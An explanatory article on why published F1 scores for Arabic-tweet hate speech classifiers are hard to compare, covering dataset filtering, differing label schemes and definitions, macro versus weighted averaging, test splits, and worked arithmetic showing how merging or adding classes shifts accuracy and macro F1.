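# Why F1 Scores for Hate Speech Detection Are Hard to Compare: Label Schemes and Class Counts in Research on Arabic Tweets

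## How a hate speech classifier is scored

Hate speech detection uses software to find text that attacks people for a characteristic they share, such as religion, nationality or gender. Most research uses social media posts, above all from Twitter (now X). *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets, 70 of which came from Twitter. The software is usually a classifier, a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. Papers report its performance as a percentage, often an F1 score, which rises when the classifier finds more of the hateful texts and falls when it raises more false alarms.

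Two F1 scores for detecting hate speech in Arabic tweets are hard to compare because the papers scored different tweets, labelled under different definitions of hate speech. Husain (2020), in *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection*, reported 95% using a support vector machine, an older statistical method. This was the winning hate speech score in OSACT4, a competition at a workshop on Arabic language resources. Althobaiti (2022), in *BERT-based Approach to Arabic Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Twitter*, reported 81.8% using BERT, a neural network trained in advance on large amounts of text. Husain's score is 13 points higher, but BERT did better when Althobaiti tried both methods. On the tweets set aside for development, the best BERT model reached 81.9% for hate speech and the best support vector machine 65.4%. Husain prepared the text more elaborately, which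 may explain some of the difference between the papers. Both systems are now old, so their scores are useful as evidence about measurement rather than as a guide to what current models can do.

Two scores are comparable if the higher one would show a better detector of the same thing. By that standard even the results within Althobaiti's paper are hard to line up, although all of them come from one collection of tweets:

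| Question for the classifier | Classes | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet offensive? | 2 | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| Is it hate speech? | 2 | 93.3% | 81.8% |
| Which type of hate is it, if any? | 7 | 92.1% | 45.1% |

(The paper's results table has the first two headings swapped, so the order above follows its abstract.) Between the first row and the second, accuracy rises by more than seven points while F1 falls. In the last row, accuracy barely changes but F1 drops by almost half. Explaining these differences requires tracing the tweets from collection to scoring.

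### From tweets to a test set

Researchers first have to find hateful tweets, which are rare. Mubarak, Hassan and Chowdhury built the collection that Althobaiti used. Their paper, *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022), cites an earlier count in which only 1–2% of Arabic tweets were abusive, with hate speech rarer still. Their collection contains 1,339 hateful tweets. Even if 1% of tweets were hateful, finding that many in a random sample would have meant labelling more than 130,000 tweets.

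Researchers therefore filter tweets before labelling them. Mubarak and colleagues started with 4.4 million tweets and kept those with emojis common in insults, such as pigs, dogs and shoes. After removing duplicates and very short texts, they had 12,698 tweets, of which 35% were offensive and 11% hateful. The OSACT4 tweets were selected with a different filter, a pattern of address that translates roughly as "O … O …", and 19% were offensive and 5% hateful. The prevalence of hate in a dataset, meaning its share of the items, depends largely on the filter, so these figures don't measure how common offensive or hateful tweets are on Arabic Twitter as a whole.

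The filter also affects which kinds of hate speech end up in the dataset. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* that searching for known hate words misses every attack phrased in other words. Existing detectors performed much worse on the English test set they built with broader coverage. Keyword search is still the most common method, used for 73 of the datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

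A label scheme is the set of classes, with their definitions, that annotators choose from. Of the surveyed datasets, 34 have two classes and 24 have several mutually exclusive ones. Another 54 arrange their labels in a hierarchy, usually with a yes-or-no question at the top. Arabic schemes alone range from two classes to six or more.

For the emoji collection, three annotators from a pool of more than 190, recruited across the Arab countries, judged whether each tweet was offensive. Annotators had to answer 80% of the hidden test questions correctly to continue. All three annotators agreed on 65% of the tweets. An expert linguist checked the rest and changed 18% of the majority labels. Mubarak and colleagues then had annotators check only the offensive tweets for hate speech and its type, so every tweet labeled hateful in this collection is also labeled offensive.

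The makers of the dataset then divide the labelled tweets into three sets. The classifier learns from a training set (here 8,888 tweets), its designer compares versions on a development set (1,269), and the reported score comes from a test set (2,541) not used in either step. Althobaiti trained fifteen BERT models, one for each combination of three tasks and five ways of preparing the text, and picked the model that did best on the development set for each task. The test labels were not yet public, so the makers of the dataset scored the chosen models.

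### From predictions to a percentage

Scoring begins with a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true class, how often the classifier predicted each class. Take an invented test set of 100 tweets, 10 of them hateful and 90 normal:

| | Predicted hateful | Predicted normal |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful (10) | 6 | 4 |
| Truly normal (90) | 6 | 84 |

Every common measure reduces this table to one number. The formulas below follow *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024). For any class, "correct" is the number of its items that the classifier got right, "predicted" is the number of items the classifier assigned to the class, and "actual" is the number of items that belong to it. K is the number of classes.

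| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of a class | correct ÷ predicted | hateful 6/12 = 0.50; normal 84/88 = 0.95 |
| Recall of a class | correct ÷ actual | hateful 6/10 = 0.60; normal 84/90 = 0.93 |
| F1 of a class | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which equals 2 × correct ÷ (predicted + actual) | hateful 12/22 = 0.55; normal 168/178 = 0.94 |
| Macro F1 | sum of the class F1 scores ÷ K | (0.55 + 0.94) ÷ 2 = 0.74 |
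| Weighted F1 | sum of (prevalence × F1) over the classes | 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.90 |
| Accuracy | all correct items ÷ all items | 90/100 = 0.90 |

Precision is the share of tweets flagged as hate speech that are hate speech, and recall is the share of hate speech tweets that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. One set of predictions has produced scores of 0.55, 0.74 and 0.90, and a paper could report any of the three as "F1".

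The averages give different weight to rare classes. A program that called all 100 tweets normal would score 0.90 for accuracy, the same as the classifier above, and 0.85 for weighted F1. Its macro F1 would be only 0.47, because its F1 for the hateful class is zero and macro F1 counts both classes equally. Accuracy was higher for hate speech than for offensive language in Althobaiti's table because only about 11% of the test tweets are hateful, while 35% are offensive, so more of a classifier's accuracy comes from not flagging normal tweets.

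Husain's abstract reports an F1 score of 95% without specifying which average it is. With hate speech at 5% of the tweets, a program that labels every tweet "normal" has an accuracy of 95%, a weighted F1 of 93% and a macro F1 of 49%. The organisers of OSACT4 ranked systems by macro F1, on which 95% would be an excellent score. A weighted F1 of 95% would be a poor result, only about two points higher than that of a program that detects no hate speech.

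Such vagueness is common. Opitz went through 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, and found a formula for the metric in fewer than a quarter of them. The name "macro F1" is not enough to identify the formula, because two formulas share it. The score also depends on which classes are averaged. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026), which compares 67 systems on Arabic tasks, states that it averages over every label that occurs among the true answers or the predictions. Althobaiti's development set has no tweets that express hate over disability, and the test set has two. Under that rule, a model that never predicted this class would have its F1 averaged over six classes on the development set and seven on the test set.

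### Offensive, abusive, hateful

These calculations take the true labels as given, but the terms "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful" are hard to define precisely. In the simplest usage, "offensive" is the broadest and covers rude, insulting or obscene language, whoever its target. Calling one man a dog is offensive. Abusive language has a stronger element of intent to hurt, according to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021). Hateful language attacks people as members of a group, for example by calling everyone of a certain nationality dogs.

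Many datasets define these classes differently. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages, combines abusive and offensive tweets in one class under a single definition, alongside hate and neutral classes. *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (2020) describes "abusive" and "offensive" as interchangeable umbrella terms that usually include hateful speech as well. In *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023) compared 23 papers and found contradictory statements about how these concepts relate. For example, some papers define abuse as a kind of offence, while others use the words as synonyms.

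Whether a label scheme allows a tweet to be both offensive and hateful directly affects a classifier's score. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, examined six English datasets, one of which treats the two labels as mutually exclusive. A classifier that marks a racist insult as offensive is wrong under that scheme but right under the scheme of the Arabic emoji collection. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most of the public datasets are incompatible because they define equivalent concepts differently.

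The United Nations has a working definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on a person or group, and pejorative language about them, on the basis of identity. But the UN also stresses that international law has no universally agreed definition, as *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five matters a definition has to settle: which groups count, whether a group's dominance in society matters, who is speaking, what kind of negative reference is enough, and what consequences the speech might have. Many dataset makers leave these choices unstated or borrow them from elsewhere. Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 23 came with no definition and 71 with a borrowed one.

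The two Arabic results come from datasets that define hate speech with different lists of groups. *Overview of OSACT4 Arabic Offensive Language Detection Shared Task* (Mubarak, Darwish and colleagues) counts insults or threats against a group as hate speech, and includes political and sport affiliation among the grounds. The emoji collection lists race (with ethnicity and nationality), religion, ideology, disability, social class and gender. It doesn't list sport, so annotators had to decide whether an insult to a football club fit any of these classes. Some apparently chose ideology, since the published example for that class jeers at a club and a party.

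### Three differences that move the score

Equally good detectors can get different scores if their labels have different meanings, the scores cover different numbers of classes, or the test sets contain different tweets. Published results usually differ in all three ways.

Althobaiti's scores are more informative than most because they come from the same tweets. Detecting offensive language (84.3%) and detecting hate speech (81.8%) are both two-class tasks, but they differ in what the label means and in how many tweets have it. The 2.5-point gap therefore does not measure how much harder hate speech is to recognise than offensive language.

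The hate speech and type of hate tasks use the same hateful tweets, but the number of classes rises from two to seven and the score falls to 45.1%. Part of the fall must reflect a harder task with very few training examples for some classes. The training set has 456 tweets of gender hate, 27 of religious hate and one about disability. Part also comes from the averaging, because disability makes up one seventh of the macro F1 but has only two test tweets. A model that missed both could not score above 85.7%, however well it did on the other six classes.

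Husain's result also comes from different tweets, and the mix of classes in a test set affects F1 even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose the classifier in the example still catches 60% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags one normal tweet in fifteen. If half the test tweets are hateful, its F1 for the hateful class is 0.72. At 10% it is 0.55, and at 5% it is 0.42. Recall stays the same, but precision falls because there are more normal tweets to flag wrongly. Hate was less than half as common in Husain's tweets, so other things being equal, the score should have been lower, but it was higher. The OSACT4 tweets may have been easier to classify, their definition of hate speech may have been clearer, or Husain's preparation of the text may have been very good. We can't tell which from the two published scores alone.

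Elsafty and colleagues ran every system on the same items under the same rules, which makes the systems' scores comparable within each task but not across tasks. Their overall score averages accuracy on some of the 43 tasks with macro F1 and other measures on the rest, and they caution that this mean is not an overall accuracy.

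## Dataset surveys: the label schemes in use for Arabic tweets

Label schemes for Arabic datasets differ from one another much more than the two used for Husain's and Althobaiti's scores do. In *Toxic language detection*, Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023) reviewed 54 Arabic datasets, more than half of which contain tweets. They use "toxic" as an umbrella term for language that can do harm, from profanity to racism and threats.

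They combined more than twenty search terms, such as "hate speech", "misogyny" and "fanaticism", with the words "Arabic" and "dataset", and read about four pages of Google Scholar results for each query. When a paper introduced a new dataset, they looked for a link to the data and dropped the dataset if they couldn't find one. By their last search, in October 2023, they had collected almost five times as many Arabic datasets as any earlier survey. They described each dataset on 18 criteria, which cover its availability, its content (including the number of labels), how people annotated it and how easily others can reuse it.

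Some tweets appear in more than one of the 54 datasets, because a new version of an old dataset counted separately if it had its own link and paper and differed at all from the original. The list also leaves out datasets that have published scores but no public data, which is probably why it doesn't include ArHS, a collection by Duwairi and colleagues (2021), or the 11,000 tweets of Al-Hassan and Al-Dossari (2021). *A Systematic Review of Hate Speech Automatic Detection Using Natural Language Processing* (Jahan and Oussalah, 2021) gives the labels for those 11,000 tweets as hate, racism and sexism.

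### Two classes, three classes or more

Bensalem and colleagues list 29 datasets with two classes, 12 with three and 21 with more. Several datasets appear in more than one group because they label the same texts at more than one level of detail.

Two-class datasets differ in what they label. Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2018) labelled tweets only by whether they expressed religious hatred. Other two-class datasets cover adult content, jihadist propaganda or fanaticism among sports fans.

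Three-class schemes usually separate clean, abusive and hateful text. Mulki and colleagues (2019) used these classes for L-HSAB, a set of tweets in Levantine dialect, and Alshalan and Al-Khalifa (2020) used them for tweets from Saudi Arabia. But Mubarak, Darwish and Magdy (2017) divided tweets into obscene, offensive but not obscene, and clean, with no class for hate speech.

Larger label schemes vary the most. Some split hate speech by the group attacked, and others grade harm on a five-point scale. Raïdy and Harmanani (2023) put sexism, racism and sectarianism in one list with jokes, sayings and courtesy words, so a macro F1 over their eleven classes would depend partly on how well a classifier recognises courtesy words. Alsafari, Sadaoui and Mouhoub (2020) labelled the same tweets with two, three and then six classes. Ousidhoum and colleagues (2019) asked annotators several questions about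 each tweet, including how hostile it was, whom it targeted and how it made them feel.

The name of a task is a poor guide to what its labels cover. Bensalem and colleagues put datasets for hate speech, abuse, offensive language and cyberbullying into a single category, which made up about 40% of the collection, because the definitions in the papers didn't clearly separate them. Several papers call their task offensive language detection but instruct annotators to count hate speech as offensive. Readers often can't resolve this ambiguity by checking the annotation guidelines, because only 11 of the 54 works published them and another seven described them at length.

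### Eleven datasets side by side

The table below includes two collections that appeared after the review. *Hate speech detection with ADHAR* (Charfi, Besghaier and colleagues, 2024) presents tweets in four regional dialects and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. For *So Hateful! Building a Multi-Label Hate Speech Annotated Arabic Dataset* (Zaghouani, Mubarak and Biswas, 2024), annotators answered 13 questions about each tweet, on topics from hate speech to humour. In the table, a slash separates different questions about the same tweet.

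| Dataset | Year | Tweets | Labels | Class count | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubarak, Darwish and Magdy | 2017 | 1,100 | obscene, offensive but not obscene, clean | 3 | no hate class; 59% obscene or offensive |
| Albadi and colleagues | 2018 | 6,000 | hate, not hate (religious hate only) | 2 | 45% |
| L-HSAB | 2019 | 5,846 | hate, abusive, normal | 3 | 38% together with abusive |
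| Ousidhoum and colleagues | 2019 | 3,353 | abusive, hateful, offensive, disrespectful, fearful, normal (several can apply) | 6 | 64% together with other offensive tweets |
| OSACT4 | 2020 | 10,000 | offensive, not offensive / hate, not hate | 2 and 2 | 5% |
| Alshalan and Al-Khalifa | 2020 | 9,316 | hate, abusive, normal | 3 | not listed |
| Alsafari and colleagues | 2020 | not listed | clean, offensive or hateful / clean, offensive, hate / clean, offensive, and religious, nationality, ethnicity and gender hate | 2, 3 and 6 | not listed |
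| ArHS | 2021 | 9,833 | misogyny, racism, religious discrimination, abusive, normal | 5 | not listed |
| Emoji collection | 2022 | 12,698 | offensive, clean / race, ethnicity or nationality; religion or belief; ideology; disability or disease; social class; gender; not hate | 2 and 7 | 11% |
| ADHAR | 2024 | 4,240 | hate, not hate / nationality, religion, ethnicity, race | 2 and 4 | about 50% |
| Zaghouani and colleagues | 2024 | 15,965 | offensive, not offensive / race, religion, ideology, gender, social class, no hate | 2 and 6 | 6% |

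Reported sizes for the same dataset also differ, so they need checking. Jahan and Oussalah list 16,914 tweets for the religious hate dataset of Albadi and colleagues, which is also the size of a well-known English dataset in their survey. Charfi and colleagues list 6,000. For the Arabic tweets of Ousidhoum and colleagues, Charfi and colleagues list 4,240, which is also the size of their own dataset, ADHAR. Two other surveys list 3,353.

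Jahan and Oussalah's column for the ratio of offensive content has a similar problem. It lists 6% for a popular English dataset, which excludes another 76% of the tweets that are offensive but not hateful, while the figure for L-HSAB combines abusive and hateful tweets.

ADHAR is about half hateful by design. Charfi and colleagues searched Twitter with hate words from each dialect and collected at least 100 hateful and 100 harmless tweets for every pairing of dialect and category. They required each tweet to be clearly hateful or clearly not, which excludes disputed cases. Their best model, the Arabic language model AraBERT, reached 94% for both accuracy and F1. If it caught 94% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 6% of the others, its F1 for the hateful class would be 61% on a dataset where only 5% of tweets were hateful, as in OSACT4, even without ambiguous tweets.

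Zaghouani and colleagues had the opposite experience. They took a random sample of 600,000 tweets and used automatic tools to select 15,965 that were likely to be harmful, including all 11,000 that the tools marked as hate speech. Annotators found hate speech in 6% of the selected tweets, or fewer than 1,000, so they must have rejected roughly nine in ten of the tools' hate labels. The tools may have been inaccurate, or they may have been built with data labelled under a broader definition of hate speech.

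### Offensive language with hate inside it or beside it

Every hateful tweet in the emoji collection is also labelled offensive, whereas a tweet in L-HSAB can be labelled hateful or abusive but not both. Datasets made for the same competition can differ in this way. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (2025) describes two datasets from MAHED 2025, a shared task on Arabic text and memes. One has the classes hope, hate and "not applicable". In the other, texts are first labelled as offensive or not, and only the offensive ones are then labelled as hateful or not.

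Omar and colleagues (2020) used 20,000 posts from several platforms. Charfi and colleagues criticise them for labelling both offensive posts and hate speech as "hate".

Two invented tweets show what these choices do. One insults a single man without mentioning any group he belongs to, and the other insults everyone of a certain nationality. Going by the published class lists, annotators would label them as follows:

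| Scheme | Insult to one man | Insult to a nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji collection | offensive, not hate | offensive and hate |
| L-HSAB | abusive | hate |
| ArHS | abusive | racism |
| Albadi and colleagues | not hate | not hate |
| MAHED 2025, hope and hate set | not applicable | hate |
| Omar and colleagues | hate | hate |
| ADHAR | outside the collection | hate |

An F1 score for "hate" therefore depends on which insults a classifier has to keep out of that class. A classifier tested on L-HSAB must separate hate speech from ordinary abuse, while one tested on the data of Omar and colleagues would be correct to treat every insult as hate.

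Some of these differences are easy to undo. From the labels of the emoji collection, a researcher can derive three separate classes: 65% clean, 24% offensive but not hateful, and 11% hateful. Merging three classes into a scheme where the offensive class contains hate is riskier, because it works only if all hate speech also meets the definition of offensive language. Bensalem and colleagues note that the hate class in three-class schemes can include subtle attacks. A politely worded call to expel a minority, for example, might not count as offensive in a dataset labeled for insults and profanity.

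### Nationality and ethnicity as one class or two

The emoji collection has a single class for hate based on race, ethnicity or nationality. Alsafari and colleagues separate nationality from ethnicity, and ADHAR has a third class for race. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) distinguishes ethnicity from origin and allows a tweet to have several targets.

A tweet that abuses Black migrants from a particular country could belong to any of ADHAR's three classes. If annotators label it as race and a classifier predicts nationality, the prediction counts as an error, even though nationality also fits the tweet. In the emoji collection, both readings fall in the same class, so the prediction would count as correct. Researchers can merge detailed classes to match a coarser scheme, but splitting a broad class requires rereading the tweets.

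Similar class names can also belong to different tasks. In ADHAR, harmless tweets are assigned a category too, so predicting "nationality" means recognising what a tweet is about. AraBERT scored 95% on this task, with about 1,000 tweets per category, many found by searching for words related to that category. Althobaiti's 45.1% on the emoji collection came from a harder task that included deciding whether a tweet was hateful. The 50-point gap is therefore not evidence that AraBERT is better at identifying types of hate.

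Some schemes also lack a class for common kinds of hate. Zaghouani and colleagues found that most of the hate speech in their tweets targeted groups with a shared ideology or political affiliation. ArHS, ADHAR and the six-class scheme of Alsafari and colleagues have no class for such hate speech. Annotators using those schemes would have to call these tweets abusive or normal, force them into another class, or leave them out.

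### Misogyny as a task or a class

Mulki and Ghanem (2021) built two datasets only about misogyny, one of Levantine tweets and one for the ArMI shared task. Annotators decided whether each tweet was misogynistic and, if so, what form it took, such as discrediting women, asserting dominance over them or stereotyping them. Misogyny is one of five classes in ArHS, and the emoji collection has a gender class among its seven.

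Gender hate is also broader than misogyny. The guidelines of Zaghouani and colleagues illustrate the gender class with a tweet that calls all men scum. A perfect misogyny detector would not flag that tweet, which would lower its recall on the gender class.

The scheme also determines how much misogyny counts towards the overall score. Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.60 for misogyny or gender hate and 0.90 for every other class. Its macro F1 would be 0.75 with two classes, 0.84 with five and 0.86 with seven. The classifier detects misogyny equally poorly in all three cases, but this lowers the macro F1 less when there are more classes.

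### One dataset, different tweets

Two papers that use the same dataset may still test their models on different tweets. Bensalem and colleagues found that 27 of the 54 datasets come without a split into training and test sets. Researchers who use one of these have to make their own split or use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn.

The choice of test tweets can greatly affect a classifier's score when hate speech is rare. If a dataset had 10,000 tweets, 500 of them hateful, a random fifth of it would contain about 100 hateful tweets. A classifier that catches 60% of hateful tweets in general could catch from 50 to 70 of those 100, depending on which ones were drawn. Two papers' scores could differ by several points for this reason alone.

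Eight datasets, including those of Albadi and colleagues, Alsafari and colleagues, and Alshalan and Al-Khalifa, contain only the identification numbers of posts, partly because of the platforms' rules on sharing text. Later users have to download the tweets themselves and can't get deleted ones. Twitter's rules prohibited much of what these datasets contain, so hateful tweets have probably disappeared faster than harmless ones. If so, a copy downloaded later is smaller than the original and has a smaller share of hateful tweets.

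Bensalem and colleagues also name four datasets that don't match the papers describing them. Most discrepancies are small, but in one case the number of examples, the labels and the share of offensive text all differ. The Alshalan and Al-Khalifa dataset, one of the four, also consists of tweet IDs, so a later score on "the same" 9,316 tweets may come from a noticeably different set. Bensalem and colleagues warn that the dataset makers' own results are an unreliable baseline in that case.

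Most of these datasets have been used only in experiments by their creators, apart from a few that have become part of larger benchmarks. A reader who wants to compare two Arabic systems will therefore often find no dataset on which both have scores.

### The same variety in other languages

Label schemes vary in other languages too. Jahan and Oussalah counted 47 different labels in 69 datasets covering 21 languages. This count is only a rough measure of how much the schemes differ, because labels with different names, such as "clean" and "normal", may mean the same thing, and "hate" may mean different things in different datasets.

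More recent surveys of English data reach similar conclusions. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, examined 28 datasets suitable for systems that can give a text several labels. They found that most researchers had invented new labels, and that a set of labels was typically used for only one dataset. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) draws on 18 English datasets and reports a lack of standard definitions and categories.

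Having the same classes isn't enough to make datasets comparable. Wang and colleagues point out that two datasets with the same structure can be based on different ideas of hate, and that the shared structure makes the difference harder to notice.

None of these surveys shows how much a different label scheme raises or lowers F1. Wang and colleagues state that they didn't test how the datasets perform in use. Comparing published scores for two-class and six-class datasets wouldn't isolate this effect either, because the datasets also differ in their tweets, their annotators and the systems tried on them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to change the labels while keeping the tweets and the system the same.

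### Why researchers use different schemes

There are good reasons not to use one label scheme for every dataset. Bäumler and colleagues observe that platform moderators need to know how severe a post is, because their response may range from a warning to a ban. Organisations that collect reports of hate speech want to know which groups it targets. Police need to find threats and posts that may be criminal. A yes-or-no label is too crude for any of these purposes, and no single list of classes is ideal for all of them.

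Legal differences could also justify separate schemes, because countries disagree about which hate speech is a crime. But Bäumler and colleagues found no dataset in their survey designed to match a legal framework, so these differences explain little of the variety so far, at least in English.

Dialect is a stronger reason in Arabic. Charfi and colleagues note that a word can be harmless in one dialect and offensive in another. That supports separate guidelines and annotators who know the dialect, but it doesn't require different classes. According to Bensalem and colleagues, almost 60% of the works they reviewed don't state whether the annotators knew the dialects they were labelling.

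Researchers disagree about how much to standardise labels. Bäumler and colleagues want dataset makers to extend or combine existing sets of labels and to write new definitions only when necessary. Wang and colleagues think no single breakdown of hate speech can be complete. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea of an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified concept that brings out what an observer considers important. On this view, each dataset has its own ideal type of hate speech, which researchers should judge by whether it suits its purpose. Wang and colleagues ask dataset makers to explain their assumptions instead of adopting a common scheme.

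Wang and colleagues are right that a dataset about religious hatred doesn't need a class for misogyny. But a scheme that suits its purpose can still produce scores that mean little when compared with those from another scheme, and much of the variety among schemes has no stated purpose. Labelling at several levels, as Alsafari and colleagues did, is a partial compromise. It gives specialists the detail they need and everyone else a simple two-class score, though that score is comparable only with scores from datasets that separate the two classes in the same way.

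## Arithmetic: how merging or adding classes changes F1 and accuracy

The effect of a label scheme is easiest to see on paper, where the tweets and predictions stay fixed and only the classes change. Take 100 invented tweets, of which 80 are normal, 10 express religious hate and 10 express hate based on nationality. A classifier sorts them as follows:

| | Predicted normal | Predicted religious hate | Predicted nationality hate |
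|---|---|---|---|
| Truly normal (80) | 76 | 2 | 2 |
| Truly religious hate (10) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Truly nationality hate (10) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The classifier labels 86 of the 100 tweets correctly, so its accuracy is 0.86. F1 is 0.95 for the normal class and 0.50 for each hate class, which gives a macro F1 of 0.65.

Now merge the two hate classes. The classifier had put six hateful tweets in the wrong hate class, and under the new scheme those six count as correct:

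| | Predicted normal | Predicted hate |
|---|---|---|
| Truly normal (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Truly hate (20) | 4 | 16 |

A third scheme might ask only about religious hate, as the dataset of Albadi and colleagues does. The nationality tweets then join the normal ones in a class for everything else. The same predictions now have three sets of scores:

| Label scheme | Class count | Accuracy | F1 for hate | Macro F1 |
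|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, religious hate, nationality hate | 3 | 0.86 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Normal, hate | 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Religious hate, everything else | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

A reader who found these rows in three different papers would probably conclude that the second system was much better than the others.

The rise in macro F1 from 0.65 to 0.875 has two causes. If F1 for the merged class had stayed at 0.50, macro F1 would still have risen to 0.725, because the low hate score would count for half of the average instead of two thirds. The other 0.15 of the rise comes from the six tweets that no longer count as errors.

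No formula converts a three-class macro F1 into a two-class one, because the result depends on which classes the classifier confused. Suppose a second classifier runs on 300 tweets with the same mix of classes and never confuses the two kinds of hate with each other. It finds 16 of the 30 tweets of each kind, labels the other 14 as normal, and wrongly puts 14 normal tweets in each hate class. Its three-class macro F1 is also 0.65, but merging the two hate classes raises it to only 0.71.

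### Merging never lowers accuracy

Merging classes doesn't change the number of tweets, so accuracy could fall only if a correct prediction became wrong. But a correct prediction stays correct, because the true label and the predicted label both move to the same new class. A wrong prediction becomes correct if its true class and its predicted class are now one class, and otherwise stays wrong. Therefore:

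new accuracy = old accuracy + (tweets confused between the merged classes ÷ all tweets)

The last term can't be negative, so accuracy rises or stays the same. In the example it rises by 6 ÷ 100. The proof applies to one set of predictions scored twice. A classifier retrained on the merged labels could make different mistakes and have lower accuracy.

*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of merging classes in real confusion matrices from satellite image classification. The model labels images by crop or land cover and was tested on 37 areas in 12 countries. Merging the pairs of classes it confused most, such as forest and wetland, reduced the number of classes from 13 to 10 and raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average.

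Merging classes added 2 points to average accuracy in the United States, where it had been 65%, and 19 points in Canada, where it had been 46%. This reduced the gap between the two countries from 19 points to about 2. Two hate speech datasets could likewise look equally hard or very different depending on how finely their makers divided the classes.

Kolluru and colleagues describe the coarser classes as an operational gain, with no trade-off between detail and accuracy. That seems too generous. A map that doesn't separate forest from wetland is less useful to anyone who needs to tell them apart. Similarly, a merged hate class is less useful to an organisation that records which groups are attacked.

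### Merging can lower macro F1

Macro F1 rose in all 37 areas too, from an average of 0.24 to 0.31, but the choice of merges favoured this result. In general, merging can move macro F1 in either direction. Here is a case where it falls:

| | Predicted normal | Predicted religious hate | Predicted nationality hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly normal (20) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Truly religious hate (100) | 5 | 95 | 0 |
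| Truly nationality hate (100) | 5 | 0 | 95 |

F1 is 0.50 for the normal class and 0.95 for each hate class, so macro F1 is 0.80. The classifier never confuses the two kinds of hate, so merging them corrects no errors. Accuracy stays at 0.909, and F1 for the merged class is again 0.95. But macro F1 falls to 0.725 because the average now includes one score of 0.95 instead of two.

A short calculation gives the general rule. Let M be the macro F1 over K classes, a and b the F1 scores of the two classes to merge, and c the F1 of the merged class. The class scores add up to K × M before the merger and to K × M − a − b + c after it, when there are K − 1 of them. The new average is higher than M exactly when

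M + c > a + b

Macro F1 rises in the first example because 0.65 + 0.80 is more than 0.50 + 0.50, and falls in the second because 0.80 + 0.95 is less than 0.95 + 0.95. Merging two classes that the classifier recognises well tends to lower macro F1, because the poorly recognised classes then make up a larger share of the average.

The second example has unusually few normal tweets, but merging classes can also lower macro F1 when the mix is more typical. Suppose a dataset has 60 clean, 30 abusive and 10 hateful tweets. A classifier labels all the clean tweets correctly, but labels 5 of the abusive ones hateful and 5 of the hateful ones abusive. Its macro F1 is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.90. Merging clean and abusive into "not hate", as a researcher might do to build a simple hate speech detector, lowers macro F1 to 0.72, so the two-class task looks harder than the three-class one by that measure,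 although accuracy stays the same.

### Adding a class

Adding a class can also add new tweets to the dataset. Suppose the first 100 tweets, which had a macro F1 of 0.65, are joined by two that express hate over disability, a new class. If the classifier labels both as normal, accuracy falls only from 0.86 to 0.84, but macro F1 falls to 0.48, because the new class has an F1 of zero and counts for a quarter of the average.

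Adding an easy class has the opposite effect. If the added class instead consists of 20 polite greetings and the classifier recognises them all, accuracy rises to 0.88 and macro F1 to 0.74, although the classifier is no better at finding hate. In both cases, its predictions for the original 100 tweets do not change.

### What a classifier can score without reading the tweets

The class count also changes the score of a program that ignores the text. Suppose a program always predicts the commonest class, whose prevalence is p. Its recall for that class is 1 and its precision is p, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). F1 is zero for all other classes. The macro F1 of this baseline is therefore

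(1 ÷ K) × 2p ÷ (1 + p)

If 80% of tweets are normal, a baseline that labels every tweet normal has a macro F1 of 0.30 with three classes and 0.44 with two. Merging the two hate classes raises its macro F1 by about 0.15, even though it still detects no hateful tweets. Its accuracy is 0.80 under both schemes.

Other ways of guessing can do slightly better, but Opitz proves that no classifier that ignores the text has an expected macro F1 above 1/K on a large dataset. If a program assigns a class to a share q of tweets at random, and the class has prevalence p, its precision will be about p and its recall about q. F1 is the harmonic mean of p and q, which is never more than their ordinary average. Across all classes, p and q each add up to 1, so the F1 scores add up to at most 1. Dividing that sum by K gives the bound. A program reaches it only by guessing each class as often as it occurs.

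The upper bound on macro F1 from guessing is 0.50 for two classes, 0.33 for three and 0.14 for seven. A score of 0.45 would therefore be worse than good guessing on a two-class task but well above it on a seven-class task.

One possible remedy is to subtract the score expected from random guessing. Ermshaus, Schäfer and Leser (2025) do this in *CLaP*, a paper on finding repeated states in sensor recordings. They call it meaningless to compare F1 scores between problems with different label distributions. Their method merges similar segments of a recording as long as a score keeps improving. On a recording with nine segments showing three crops, it merged everything into one class when the score was ordinary F1. It stopped at the correct three classes when they used "classification gain", which is macro F1 minus the expected score of random guessing. By their formula, that expected score is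 1/K for K classes.

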